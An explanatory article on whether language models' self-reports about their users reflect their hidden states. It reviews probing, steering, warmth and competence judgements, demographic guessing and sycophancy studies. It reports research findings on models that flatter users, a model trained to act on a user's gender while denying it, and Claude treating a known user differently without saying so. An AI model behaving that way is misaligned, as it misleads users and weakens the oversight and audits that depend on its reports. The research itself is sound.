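# How reliable language models' reports about their users are as measurements of the model's internal state

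## How a language model forms an impression of its user, and how it is asked about it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which piece of text comes next. A user's spelling, tone and choice of subject carry hints about them. The model's internal activity reflects many of these hints, and they can shape its replies. When asked directly for its impression of the user, the model usually gives a fluent answer. Researchers who treat that answer as a measurement of the internal activity need to know how closely the two match, and experiments published since 2025 suggest that they often match poorly.

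*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) includes a curt message that begins "What's the point of even having a chatbot" and complains that the bot cannot answer a complicated question unless the user explains it all over again. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote the message after the researchers asked it for one from a user who was "mean and sporadic". Suppose a model responds to this message by apologising and inviting the user to restate the question. The user then types "What is your impression of me?" and tells the model to reply only with a favourable word (warm, competent) or its opposite (cold, incompetent). The answer "warm" would be typical, since Deas and McKeown found that answers to this question lean heavily positive, but it would be a strange conclusion to draw from the message.

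Deas and McKeown ask their question in the first person, with the user asking for the model's impression of them. They also ask it in the third person, showing the model the same message as a piece of text and asking for its impression of the unnamed author.

### Warmth and competence

The answer words come from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that Susan Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002. According to the model, people judge one another on warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly or hostile someone's intentions seem, and competence is how able they seem to act on those intentions. Psychologists apply the model to groups as well as individuals. People tend to rate their own group high on both dimensions and stereotyped outsiders low on at least one. When one person judges another, warmth tends to carry more weight than competence.

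A message can score high on one dimension and low on the other. When Deas and McKeown asked Llama-3.1 8B for a message from a "caring" and "unintelligent" user, it wrote a friendly, badly misspelt request for help with a new laptop. The complaint about the chatbot, by contrast, belongs at the bottom of both scales.

Deas and McKeown chose this model because it is simple and well established, and because earlier work had found that warmth and competence account for 54 to 63 percent of the variation in stereotypes that language models generate. The two dimensions leave much of the variation unexplained, and psychologists have since split warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and agency. A single warmth score can't represent a charming liar well, because he is high on sociability and low on morality.

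### What happens inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a token's numbers using the text before that token. The numbers at a given layer are the model's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at each of them the hidden state for one token consists of 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

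Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict how text continues, using a large collection of human writing. An angry customer's letter continues differently from a courteous customer's, so a network that encodes the difference predicts better. Deas and McKeown compare this to a person who meets a stranger and draws on past dealings with similar people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its replies. This can change what the model writes about a person but may not remove what it encodes about them, which is one reason to test base models and assistants separately.

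To find out whether hidden states contain some property of the user, researchers train a probe. They gather messages with known labels, say warm and cold, run each one through the model and store the hidden state *h* from one layer. They then fit a simple formula, most often logistic regression:

p(warm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the further *h* lies along it, the higher the probability of "warm". Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe also works on messages outside its training set, the hidden states contain information that separates the two labels, but this does not show whether the model uses that information.

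Steering tests whether a direction in a model's hidden state affects its replies. Researchers add a direction *v* to the hidden state *h* while the model runs, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and leave the text of the conversation unchanged. If the reply changes, and adding a random vector of the same size does not have the same effect, the direction probably plays some part in producing the reply. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, computed each direction by subtracting the average internal representation for one kind of user from the average for another. By adding such a direction, they could change a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story without changing the prompt.

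Early evidence that chat models encode information about their users came in 2024, when Yida Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model that Meta had released the year before. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes how they displayed these readings on a panel beside the chat window, where people could watch the user model and change it. The term "user model" is still used for all the information about a user that a model encodes during a conversation and that can shape its replies.

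The finding extends beyond LLaMa2Chat-13B, which is several generations old. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. Their causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through a particular internal stage, suggested that the user model helps determine the reply. Holmov and colleagues have since extended this to 13 attributes, including the user's intent and emotional state, in three newer models.

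Holmov and colleagues also give a reason for caution about how researchers train these probes. Much of the earlier work introduced the user through artificial cues, such as a sentence declaring the user's gender. When Holmov and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from prompts of that kind, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only around 0.4 on natural conversations. The probes may not be responsible for the whole drop. For the natural conversations, the "correct" label was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, so part of the drop could come from a gap between what the model encodes and what it answers.

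### Four things that "the model's impression" can mean

Deas and McKeown use "impression" as an analogy and do not suggest that a model perceives anyone. Even as an analogy the word is slippery, because it can refer to any of these:

- The traits the user really has. A person who types that complaint may be kind and perfectly able, and on a third attempt at the same question.
- The information encoded in hidden states. A probe might place the complaint low on both warmth and competence.
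- The disposition to treat the user in some way. The model might hedge more with this user, or explain less, or behave exactly as it does with everybody else.
- What the model answers when someone asks. In the opening case, "warm".

So a kind person could send a message that the model encodes as hostile, get the same patient help as anyone, and then read that they come across as warm. Here the answer happens to be true of the person, and it would still be wrong as a report of the hidden state. (In the experiment no person typed the complaint at all, so the traits in the researchers' request have to stand in for real ones.)

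A model's hidden states can misrepresent whole groups of real people. Deas and McKeown applied their probes to tweets in African American Language, the variety of English associated with most, though not all, African Americans. In Llama-3.1 8B, these tweets received lower readings for both warmth and competence than tweets in the English of white Americans. The two sets of tweets also differed in content, so the researchers repeated the test on paired texts with parallel content. The gap remained, large for competence and smaller for warmth. Dialect is not evidence of incompetence, so these readings reveal the model's associations, not the writers' traits. Holmov and colleagues argue that when a study measures a model's impression of its user, facts about the actual user cannot settle whether a reading is right.

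A model's answers about its user can also differ from what it encodes. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.2 3B to sort 600 conversations by the user's age group. Some probes reached 95 percent accuracy. But when the study asked the model to choose between child, adolescent, adult and older adult, it mostly chose "child", whoever the user was. Asking for a code word instead of the age group did not fix this.

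The result is only suggestive. Before reading the hidden state, the author added the words "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation, and a commenter pointed out that this phrase, or the topic of conversation, might leak the answer to the probe. A probe that only distinguished topics, such as dinosaurs and retirement plans, could appear to detect age. Llama-3.2 3B is also a small model and may be bad at this sort of question. Steering the hidden state towards the true age group made the stated answers more accurate, so the direction can influence what the model writes. But steering supplies the right answer from outside, so the improvement doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction when asked about a user's age.

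A language model can act on an impression of its user that it denies having. In the clearest example, researchers trained this behavior deliberately. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to give advice suited to a user of one particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender if asked. The model learned to do both, but the experiment doesn't show how often this combination arises in ordinary training.

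In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested ordinary Claude models on tasks under 280 different user identities. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude reported 5 percentage points less confidence that it would do what it had just said it would do. It was also 7.3 points less likely to respond to her borderline requests with suspicion. Yet the model's written reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in less than 1 percent of 14,066 runs. Most shifts for other people were smaller, and the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning in these runs, which may leave things out. More importantly, a model that doesn't mention recognising a user hasn't denied it. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly what it knew about users whose name and profession were in the context,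 it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 percent of the famous ones. They did not ask whether it treated those users differently.

A model can also encode something about a user without treating that user differently. It might encode that a user is poor and still give the same salary advice it gives a rich one. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the general relation between internal state and output in assistants that keep information about a user between conversations. The system assembles a state C from what it has stored, depending on the user, the subject and the request q, and produces an output o with probability p(o | q, C). The output is evidence about C but does not display it, so an observer who sees only replies has to infer C from them.

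### Ways of asking, and who depends on the answers

Any answer a model gives when asked to rate or classify something is a prompted judgement. If the question is about the model's own state, including its impression of the user, the answer is a self-report. The wording of a question doesn't always determine which one the researcher gets. "What is your impression of me?" requests a self-report, but a model could answer it by making a new judgement of the user's message, as it would for any other text.

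Holmov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions instead of a forced choice between two words, and read the probability the model assigns to each option letter. Because the order of options affects models' answers, the researchers rotate the options, vary the question, and average the results. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, use a more open format. They show the model a message from "User A" and ask for its three most likely "mental models" of that user, each with a probability. In a second version, the model scores User A from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user is right and whether the user wants validation.

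Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with the user. On messages about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of User A, and the researchers concluded that sycophancy comes partly from the models' assumption that people want it. They also trained probes to predict the scores from hidden states, then steered the models along the resulting directions, which changed how sycophantic the replies were. Steering a model towards "the user is seeking objectivity" made it more sycophantic, the opposite of what the label suggests. A sensible-looking score can evidently correspond to something inside the model that its label describes badly.

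Other people rely on prompted judgements with fewer checks. An auditor looking for bias may ask a chatbot to rate users who write in different dialects. If the chatbot calls everyone competent, the auditor misses a gap like the one Deas and McKeown found in hidden states. A developer who uses prompted judgements to learn why an assistant personalises its advice may correct an assumption that did not affect the advice. Research on the possible welfare of AI systems also draws on self-reports, and it is even harder to say how those could be checked independently.

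Errors in the answers can also carry over into probes. Both Cheng and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues train their probes on labels taken from prompted judgements. If those judgements are skewed, a probe can reproduce the skew and score well for doing so. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that what they call the model's beliefs may depend on how they ask, even after rotating and averaging.

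## What models say about users when asked

Before training any probes, Deas and McKeown tried the simpler method of asking three open models: Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, and OLMo-2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. All three models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already gone through post-training.

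### How the study worked

To mark an answer right or wrong, the researchers needed messages whose warmth and competence they already knew. They took 131 adjectives that describe warm or cold people, such as "compassionate" and "unfriendly", and 104 that describe competent or incompetent people, such as "brilliant" and "helpless". They asked each model to write a message to a chatbot from a user with one of these traits, or with one of each kind ("friendly and meticulous"). They used every pair in both orders and generated ten messages per request, for a total of 274,830 per model.

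Each model then judged the messages it had written. In the first-person version, the message was the user's first turn and "What is your impression of me?" was the second. In the third-person version, a question about the author of "the following text" came before the message. Both versions used separate questions for warmth and competence and restricted each answer to two words.

An answer is correct if it matches the trait behind the message, so a message from a "compassionate" user should get the answer "warm". Deas and McKeown call the percentage of correct answers self-consistency, because the same model writes the messages and judges them. The table lists this percentage alongside the percentage of favourable answers.

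| Model | Question | Warmth: correct (%) | Answered "warm" (%) | Competence: correct (%) | Answered "competent" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | First person | 47.7 | 100.0 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Third person | 61.5 | 21.1 | 59.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | First person | 51.7 | 95.9 | 51.9 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Third person | 80.8 | 52.5 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | First person | 47.7 | 99.5 | 56.7 | 75.2 |
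| OLMo-2 7B | Third person | 74.0 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 60.3 |

The models judge warmth correctly 48 to 52 percent of the time when asked in the first person, which is about chance, and 62 to 81 percent of the time when asked in the third person. Their accuracy on competence improves less, from 52–57 percent to 60–65 percent.

Favourable answers account for most of the first-person failure. All three models answer "warm" at least 96 percent of the time, although fewer than half the messages came from warm traits. This bias mostly shrinks in the third person, and for Llama-3.2 1B it reverses. That model calls every user warm in the first person, but in the third person it calls the unnamed author of the same messages cold nearly four times out of five.

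These percentages can make a preference look stronger than it is. A small lead in probability is enough to decide which word a model writes, and the word doesn't show how large the lead was. Llama-3.1 8B chose "competent" for 98 percent of first-person messages, but on average "competent" led "incompetent" by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.2 1B chose "warm", the average lead was 0.88.

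### Separating skew from discrimination

Llama-3.2 1B answered "warm" to every first-person question and still got 47.7 percent right. It was right only about the warm messages, so its accuracy is just their share of the test, which is 48.1 percent by Deas and McKeown's counts (131,670 of 273,790). They don't explain the 0.4-point difference, though a few discarded or unusable answers could account for it. If 90 percent of the messages had been warm, the same model would have scored about 90 percent without being any better at judging them.

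Accuracy therefore mixes two things that a researcher would want to know separately. One is discrimination, or how much the model's answers differ between warm and cold messages. The other is skew, or how far the answers lean one way whatever the message. To pull them apart, let *h* be the share of warm messages that the model calls warm (its hit rate), *f* the share of cold messages that it also calls warm (its false-alarm rate), and *p* the share of messages that are warm. Then:

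accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

share of "warm" answers = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Deas and McKeown report the two quantities on the left, but not *h* or *f*. If we assume *p* is 0.48, we can solve the equations for both. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (1 − p)(2f − 1). For Llama-3.1 8B in the first person, this difference is 0.959 − 0.517 = 0.442, so *f* is about 0.93. Substituting that value into either equation gives an *h* of about 0.99.

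The next table shows the same calculation for every model and question, with *p* set to 0.52 for competence. None of its figures appear in the paper, and all depend on the assumed shares.

| Model | Question | Warm messages called "warm" (%) | Cold messages called "warm" (%) | Competent messages called "competent" (%) | Incompetent messages called "competent" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | First person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
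| Llama-3.2 1B | Third person | 32 | 11 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | First person | 99 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Third person | 85 | 23 | 72 | 43 |
| OLMo-2 7B | First person | 99 | 100 | 81 | 69 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Third person | 94 | 44 | 71 | 49 |

A model that can't tell warm from cold would have the same figure in both warmth columns. For Llama-3.1 8B, the two figures differ by 7 points when the question is in the first person and by 62 points when it is in the third. The model can evidently sort most of these messages by warmth, but its first-person answers reflect very little of that ability.

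The little that remains is concentrated in the unfavourable answers. Out of every 1,000 messages, Llama-3.1 8B answers "cold" in the first person for about 41, and roughly 38 of those come from cold traits. So a first-person "cold" from this model is right about 94 percent of the time, or 99 percent if *p* is 47.7 percent, the share that Llama-3.2 1B's score implies. A "warm" is right half the time, barely more than the 48 percent of messages that are warm. The model also calls only 7 percent of the cold messages cold.

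It would be risky to carry the 94 percent over to real conversations. The test set has roughly equal numbers of warm and cold messages, and an ordinary set of users may contain far fewer cold ones. If only one message in twenty were cold and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the model's few mistakes about warm users would outnumber its correct "cold" answers, and "cold" would be right only about 43 percent of the time. (This figure is fragile, because it depends on an error rate of around half a percent among warm messages. With *p* at 47.7 percent it comes out closer to 85.)

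The pattern also doesn't hold across models. OLMo-2 also answers "cold" very rarely in the first person, but it is no more accurate than if it always answered "warm", so its "cold" answers are right about half the time at best. Llama-3.1 8B's first-person "incompetent" answers are right about as often as they would be if assigned to messages at random. The same model's unfavourable answers can be informative for one trait but not for another.

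The third-person answers are also skewed. OLMo-2 classifies 44 percent of cold messages as warm, so it still leans positive after the change of question, though less strongly. Llama-3.2 1B leans negative and recognises only 32 percent of warm messages. Its 62 percent accuracy on warmth comes largely from classifying cold messages correctly. Changing the question improves discrimination in all three models, but the answers still need correcting for a lean that differs from model to model.

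### What the study leaves open

Some answers scored as wrong may be reasonable responses to badly labelled messages. When Deas and McKeown asked Llama-3.1 8B for a message from a "fake" and "creative" user, it wrote as a renowned "temporal archaeologist" who politely asks for help with a rift in space-time. "Fake" is a cold trait in this scheme, so "warm" would be scored as wrong, although most readers would probably give that answer. OLMo-2's message from an "unperceptive" and "supportive" user is "Hi there, can you help me with something?", which gives a judge almost no evidence of the user's traits.

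The researchers checked the labels by having four human annotators read pairs of messages and choose the warmer or more competent one. The annotators' choices matched the original traits well for warmth (Cohen's kappa 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) and somewhat less well for competence (0.60). This agreement supports the labels overall, though the lower figure for competence may partly explain why the models scored worse on that trait. But comparing two messages is easier than judging one alone, so the human results do not show what score a model could reach on the test.

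Bad labels can't explain the gap between the two questions, since each model judged the same messages both times. But the questions also differ in position and format. The first-person question comes after the message, in a later turn of a conversation, while the third-person question comes before the message and presents it as a text to be assessed. A model may process the message differently when the question comes first. To isolate the effect of "me", a researcher would need to keep the position and format fixed and change only the wording from first to third person.

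Both of Deas and McKeown's published questions list the favourable word first, and neither the main text nor the appendix on this experiment describes a test with the order reversed. Since the order of options affects models' answers, part of the positive skew could come from a preference for the first option. That preference is unlikely to explain all of the skew, because the third-person question lists the words in the same order and Llama-3.2 1B mostly picks the second. The order could still matter more when the question comes at the end of a conversation than when it comes before a text.

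The forced choice also distorts the answers. A user who asks for a bread recipe in one neutral sentence is neither warm nor cold, but a model limited to those two words has to pick one. Some of the 96 to 100 percent of answers that were "warm" might have been neutral if the model had been given a middle option.

The models also invented all the messages that they then judged. An invented message from a "mean" user tends to be obviously mean, while real users are often curt, tired or hard to read. If anything, this should have made the test easier.

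The models are small and, by the standards of October 2026, old. Deas and McKeown used only models of this size because of the computing power that probing requires. There is no known replication on larger or newer models, so it is unclear whether a current frontier model would call nearly every user warm. Even within the same paper, not all of the base models lean positive.

### Default answers that are not compliments

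Models give lopsided answers both when asked whether a user is warm or competent and when asked about factual attributes, such as whether the user is male or lives in a city. Flattery could explain the answers about warmth and competence, since "warm" and "competent" are compliments, but calling someone male or a city-dweller does not flatter them.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that reveal nothing explicit about who is asking, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They told each model to look for clues about the person and choose a gender (male or female), a race (White or Black), an income level (low or high), a location (urban or rural) and an education level (low or high). The instructions did not offer "unknown" as an answer, but a model could still decline to choose, and the researchers counted how often it did.

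GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 chose an answer nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Other models answered selectively. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, assigned a level of education for over 95 percent of the questions but seldom guessed race or gender. Model size didn't predict how often a model declined, and some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones.

When models did choose, the user they typically picked was a White man with a high income and a good education who lived in a city. "Black" was a rare answer in every model family, and "rural" was almost absent. Guesses about gender varied more between models. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed male for 157 questions and female for 53, while Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed male for 57 and female for 82. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, made almost no difference to its pattern of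 answers.

Models often gave no reason for labeling a user male, or called it a neutral assumption, but they usually gave a reason for labeling a user female, such as an interest in caregiving or planning. For a question about going on a cruise, one model explained that it labeled the user female because the user was planning ahead, and White because more White people take cruises.

Guesses of high income and a good education could be compliments, but "white" and "urban" are harder to explain that way, and those guesses were at least as lopsided. A simpler explanation is that a model with little evidence guesses the group it associates most with this kind of question. Panda and colleagues treat every such guess as an error because, they argue, the questions contain no evidence. That seems slightly too strict, since a question about ethical hacking is probably some evidence of gender. But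 weak evidence that varied from question to question would not by itself produce "urban" almost every time.

The instructions partly explain the guesses, because asking a model to look for clues implies that there are some. In a second version, Panda and colleagues told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the question contained no clear clues. Most of the guesses disappeared, although several models still called users highly educated. Since this version added both a warning and a new option, it does not show which change reduced the guessing. Because one paragraph of instructions could remove most of the guesses, the first version's answers are weak evidence of any settled opinion of the user.

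Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affect how models reply. They had three models answer each question without a specified gender, then for a male user and for a female user. The reply without a specified gender tended to be slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The researchers interpreted this as silent personalisation, but a question's topic could influence both the guess and the reply without the guess affecting the reply.

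### When the answer stays the same and the advice changes

The most useful comparison with Deas and McKeown's results comes from a study that includes two of the same models. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2 to infer a user's race (Black, White or Unknown) from requests for medical, legal or salary advice. Some requests had no cue to race. Others used African American Language or came with a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement of the user's race.

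When requests contained no demographic cue, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered "White" nearly every time, although "Unknown" was an option. GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". As in *DAIQ*, the instructions encouraged guessing. They said that most of the texts contained demographic cues and asked for a best guess even from weak signals. But all three models received the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why two of them chose "White".

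When the request stated that the user was Black, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99 percent of the time and OLMo-2 65 percent. Subtler cues had little effect on the answers. Llama-3.1 identified users as Black in 14.5 percent of requests in African American Language and in 5 to 11 percent of those with names common among Black Americans. GPT-5.2 did so in 36 percent of requests with names from one list, but in under 10 percent of those in African American Language. When given earlier conversations with Black users, all three models answered "Black" less than 2 percent of the time.

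These questions were in the third person and described the request as text to be classified, so replacing "me" with "the user" doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will distinguish between messages. Llama-3.1 8B can distinguish invented cold and warm messages fairly well, yet it answers "White" to almost everything when the cues to race are faint. Answering "White" so often may even be sensible. A model that has to guess without evidence will be right most often if it names the largest group, and most people in the United States are White. That reasoning doesn't justify answering "warm" so often in Deas and McKeown's test set, where slightly fewer than half the messages were warm, although a model can't know the proportions in a test set.

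OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet rewriting requests in African American Language changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. Its average answers shifted by 4 to 8 percent, up for two of the three kinds of advice and down for the third. An auditor who asked OLMo-2 about the user's race would get "White" for both versions of a request and might wrongly conclude that dialect made no difference.

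Tonneau and colleagues think that the wording itself can alter the advice without any inference about race, so OLMo-2 may not internally represent these users as Black. They also caution that a model's guesses are not direct evidence of its internal representations. Still, the race that the model named helped to predict its advice in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race the researchers had tried to signal. GPT-5.2 suggested a salary about $1,200 higher for the same job when it named a user as Black instead of White, and Llama-3.1 suggested one about $430 higher. These are statistical associations, so they can't establish that the guess caused the higher figure.

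### Real conversations and a newer model

Most of the evidence so far comes from short messages written by researchers or models. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) instead used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had described themselves in a survey. They expected little from small models, citing the "White" default in Llama-3.1 8B, so they used Kimi K2.6, a newer and more powerful model, with its extended reasoning switched off. They asked it to choose the user's age group, gender, ethnicity and four other attributes from fixed lists with no "unknown" option. Kimi answered for 7,481 conversations and refused for the rest, most of which were on controversial subjects.

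The researchers compared Kimi with a rule that always names the most common group. Kimi clearly beat the rule on gender (58.6 against 49.8) and on whether the user was a native English speaker (70.4 against 58.9). These scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage correct when every conversation gets one answer. Kimi did no better than the rule on the other five attributes. It scored 68.4 on ethnicity, against 73.2 for the rule, and only 33.0 on education, about what random guessing would get, against 59.7 for the rule.

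Kimi also chose the largest groups too often, including men, people aged 18 to 34 and native speakers. So default answers also occur in larger models and on requests written by people, though Kimi defaulted less completely than OLMo-2. Kimi did better than random guessing on every attribute except education, so its answers contain some information even though it lost to the rule. A model can pick up real differences between users and still score below a constant answer when one group is large enough. Llama-3.2 1B, by contrast, can score close to 50 percent on warmth without picking up any differences.

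## Why the answers lean positive

Llama-3.1 8B can sort most messages by warmth, but it answers "warm" to nearly every user who asks. At least four explanations are plausible. They differ in when the positive lean would appear during training and whom it would favour.

- The answer format may favour one option. Both of Deas and McKeown's questions list "warm" and "competent" first, and a model may assign those words a higher probability for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. The lean should then be similar whoever the question is about, and it should shrink or reverse when the words change places.
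- Training text may teach politeness to a person's face. People are often kinder to someone directly than they are about that person to others, and a model trained to predict human writing would pick this up. A base model should then already give more favourable answers about "me" than about an absent author.
- Post-training may reward pleasing the user, which would make the lean a form of sycophancy. It should appear or grow during post-training, favour the user over other people, and depend on what the user seems to want to hear.
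- Post-training may give the assistant a warm persona. The lean should again grow during post-training, but the model should also describe itself in warm terms, and the user's wishes should matter less.

Several of these could be true at once. Sycophancy and a warm persona are especially hard to separate, because both would come from post-training.

### What base models answer

Deas and McKeown cautiously suggest that post-training may bring out the positive lean. Their evidence comes from repeating their experiment with the base versions of the same three models. The table compares those results with the results for the post-trained versions.

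| Model | Question | "Warm", base model (%) | "Warm", post-trained (%) | "Competent", base model (%) | "Competent", post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | First person | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Third person | 91.9 | 21.1 | 99.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | First person | 48.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Third person | 6.9 | 52.5 | 99.6 | 58.2 |
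| OLMo-2 7B | First person | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 75.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Third person | 99.4 | 68.2 | 99.4 | 60.3 |

Only Llama-3.1 8B's answers about warmth fit the suggestion that post-training causes the positive lean. Its base version labels 48 percent of users warm, and its post-trained version labels 96 percent warm. The other ten base-model figures are above 90 percent, so in those cases the lean existed before post-training.

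Post-training lowered five of the six third-person figures by between 31 and 71 points but barely changed most of the first-person figures. It therefore made most of these models more even-handed about an unnamed author but not about the user. Sycophancy, a warm persona, or the different layouts of the two questions could have kept the first-person answers positive.

The base models' lean seems to come mostly from the answer format. The base version of Llama-3.1 8B answers "competent" 99.59 percent of the time to both questions. Politeness to the user can't explain the identical rates, because it should raise the rate less for an absent author. The model may be more likely to choose the first word on the list, or "competent" may be more common than "incompetent" in that position. The published figures can't separate these possibilities.

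Llama-3.1 8B's answers about warmth are the best evidence here that politeness in the training text makes answers about the user lean positive. The base version answers "warm" 41 points more often about the user than about the unnamed author. Post-training made both answers more positive but barely changed the gap, which rose to 43 points. This is only one trait in one model, and the two questions differ in more than the person they ask about.

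The base model's 48 percent probably reflects weak judgement rather than accuracy, even though about 48 percent of the messages came from warm traits. A model that answered at random would produce a similar figure, and Deas and McKeown say that the base models' answers matched the original traits poorly, though they don't give percentages.

The comparison is also flawed because the base models received different prompts. A base model has not learned to take turns in a chat, so the researchers wrote the exchange as a transcript with speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant". In the first-person version, they put the message and the question into a single turn. They also began the answer with "You are" or "The author is". The post-trained models got the first-person question as a separate turn and had to begin the answer themselves. Any difference between the two versions of a model could come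 from the training, the prompt or both.

Prompting the base model with a transcript that includes an "Assistant" also makes it a poor example of a model without a persona. Because recent training text contains many chatbot conversations, the base model may predict what a courteous assistant would write. Giving the post-trained model the same transcript would at least remove the difference in prompts.

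### Does the model favour the user?

Chatbots do flatter their users, including in recent models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often, by comparing the praise in a reply with the praise that the situation deserved:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

Warranted praise goes up when a person does better than expected, so a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. The researchers had a language model score the praise in each reply and fitted the formula for warranted praise to their own judgements of 1,000 replies.

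By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users too much in 12.0 percent of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3 percent. The rate varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0.3 percent on chemistry questions and 41.9 percent on moral reasoning. The same model told a user that the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" had a poetic quality.

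"What is your impression of me?" is much more like a moral question than a chemistry question, because there is no answer key to check the reply against. A generous reply is therefore hard to call false. People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two schoolteachers with over 30 years of experience agreed only moderately with each other about which replies were excessive (Cohen's kappa 0.58), and a little less with the researchers (0.45 on average).

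High rates of praise can't by themselves show that a model favours the user, because the model might praise the same shallow argument from anybody. To test this, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change only the stated author.

*Syco-bench* tests how much models flatter and defer to their users. One of its four parts measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user instead of someone else. Models differ substantially on each part, which suggests that favouring the user is not a fixed result of post-training. But this part tests judgements of ideas, and a model could overrate a user's business plan without thinking the user is kind.

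Authorship labels can have large effects. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), researchers told judges that a human or an AI had written a passage. The labels shifted the literary judgements of 13 models by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for human judges. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people. If that is right, a model might favour a text because a human wrote it, whether or not that human is the user. Comparing "I wrote this" with "an AI wrote this" would then exaggerate how much the model favours its user, so it would be fairer to compare "I wrote this" with "another person wrote this".

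### Flattering answers in personality tests

Before anyone measured models' impressions of users, researchers had found a similar lean in what models say about themselves. Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for people describing themselves as they think they ought to be. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in models with a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism.

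The researchers varied how many questions a model saw at once. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions per prompt instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Llama 3's scores moved by 0.98 when the researchers went from one question to ten, and the older Llama 2's by only 0.18. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality test from five questions more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions.

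The positive lean may come partly from a tendency to agree with whatever a question states. To test this, Salecha and colleagues rewrote every item so that agreeing with it counted toward the opposite end of the trait. The shift in GPT-4's scores fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so this tendency may explain some of the effect but not all. They did not compare base models with post-trained ones, and they left the role of preference training to later work.

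In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and filled in a questionnaire twice for each person, first with instructions to be honest and then with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction produced large shifts towards desirable answers. The shifts were much smaller when the model had to choose between two statements that were about equally desirable, and the answers still largely reflected the invented personalities.

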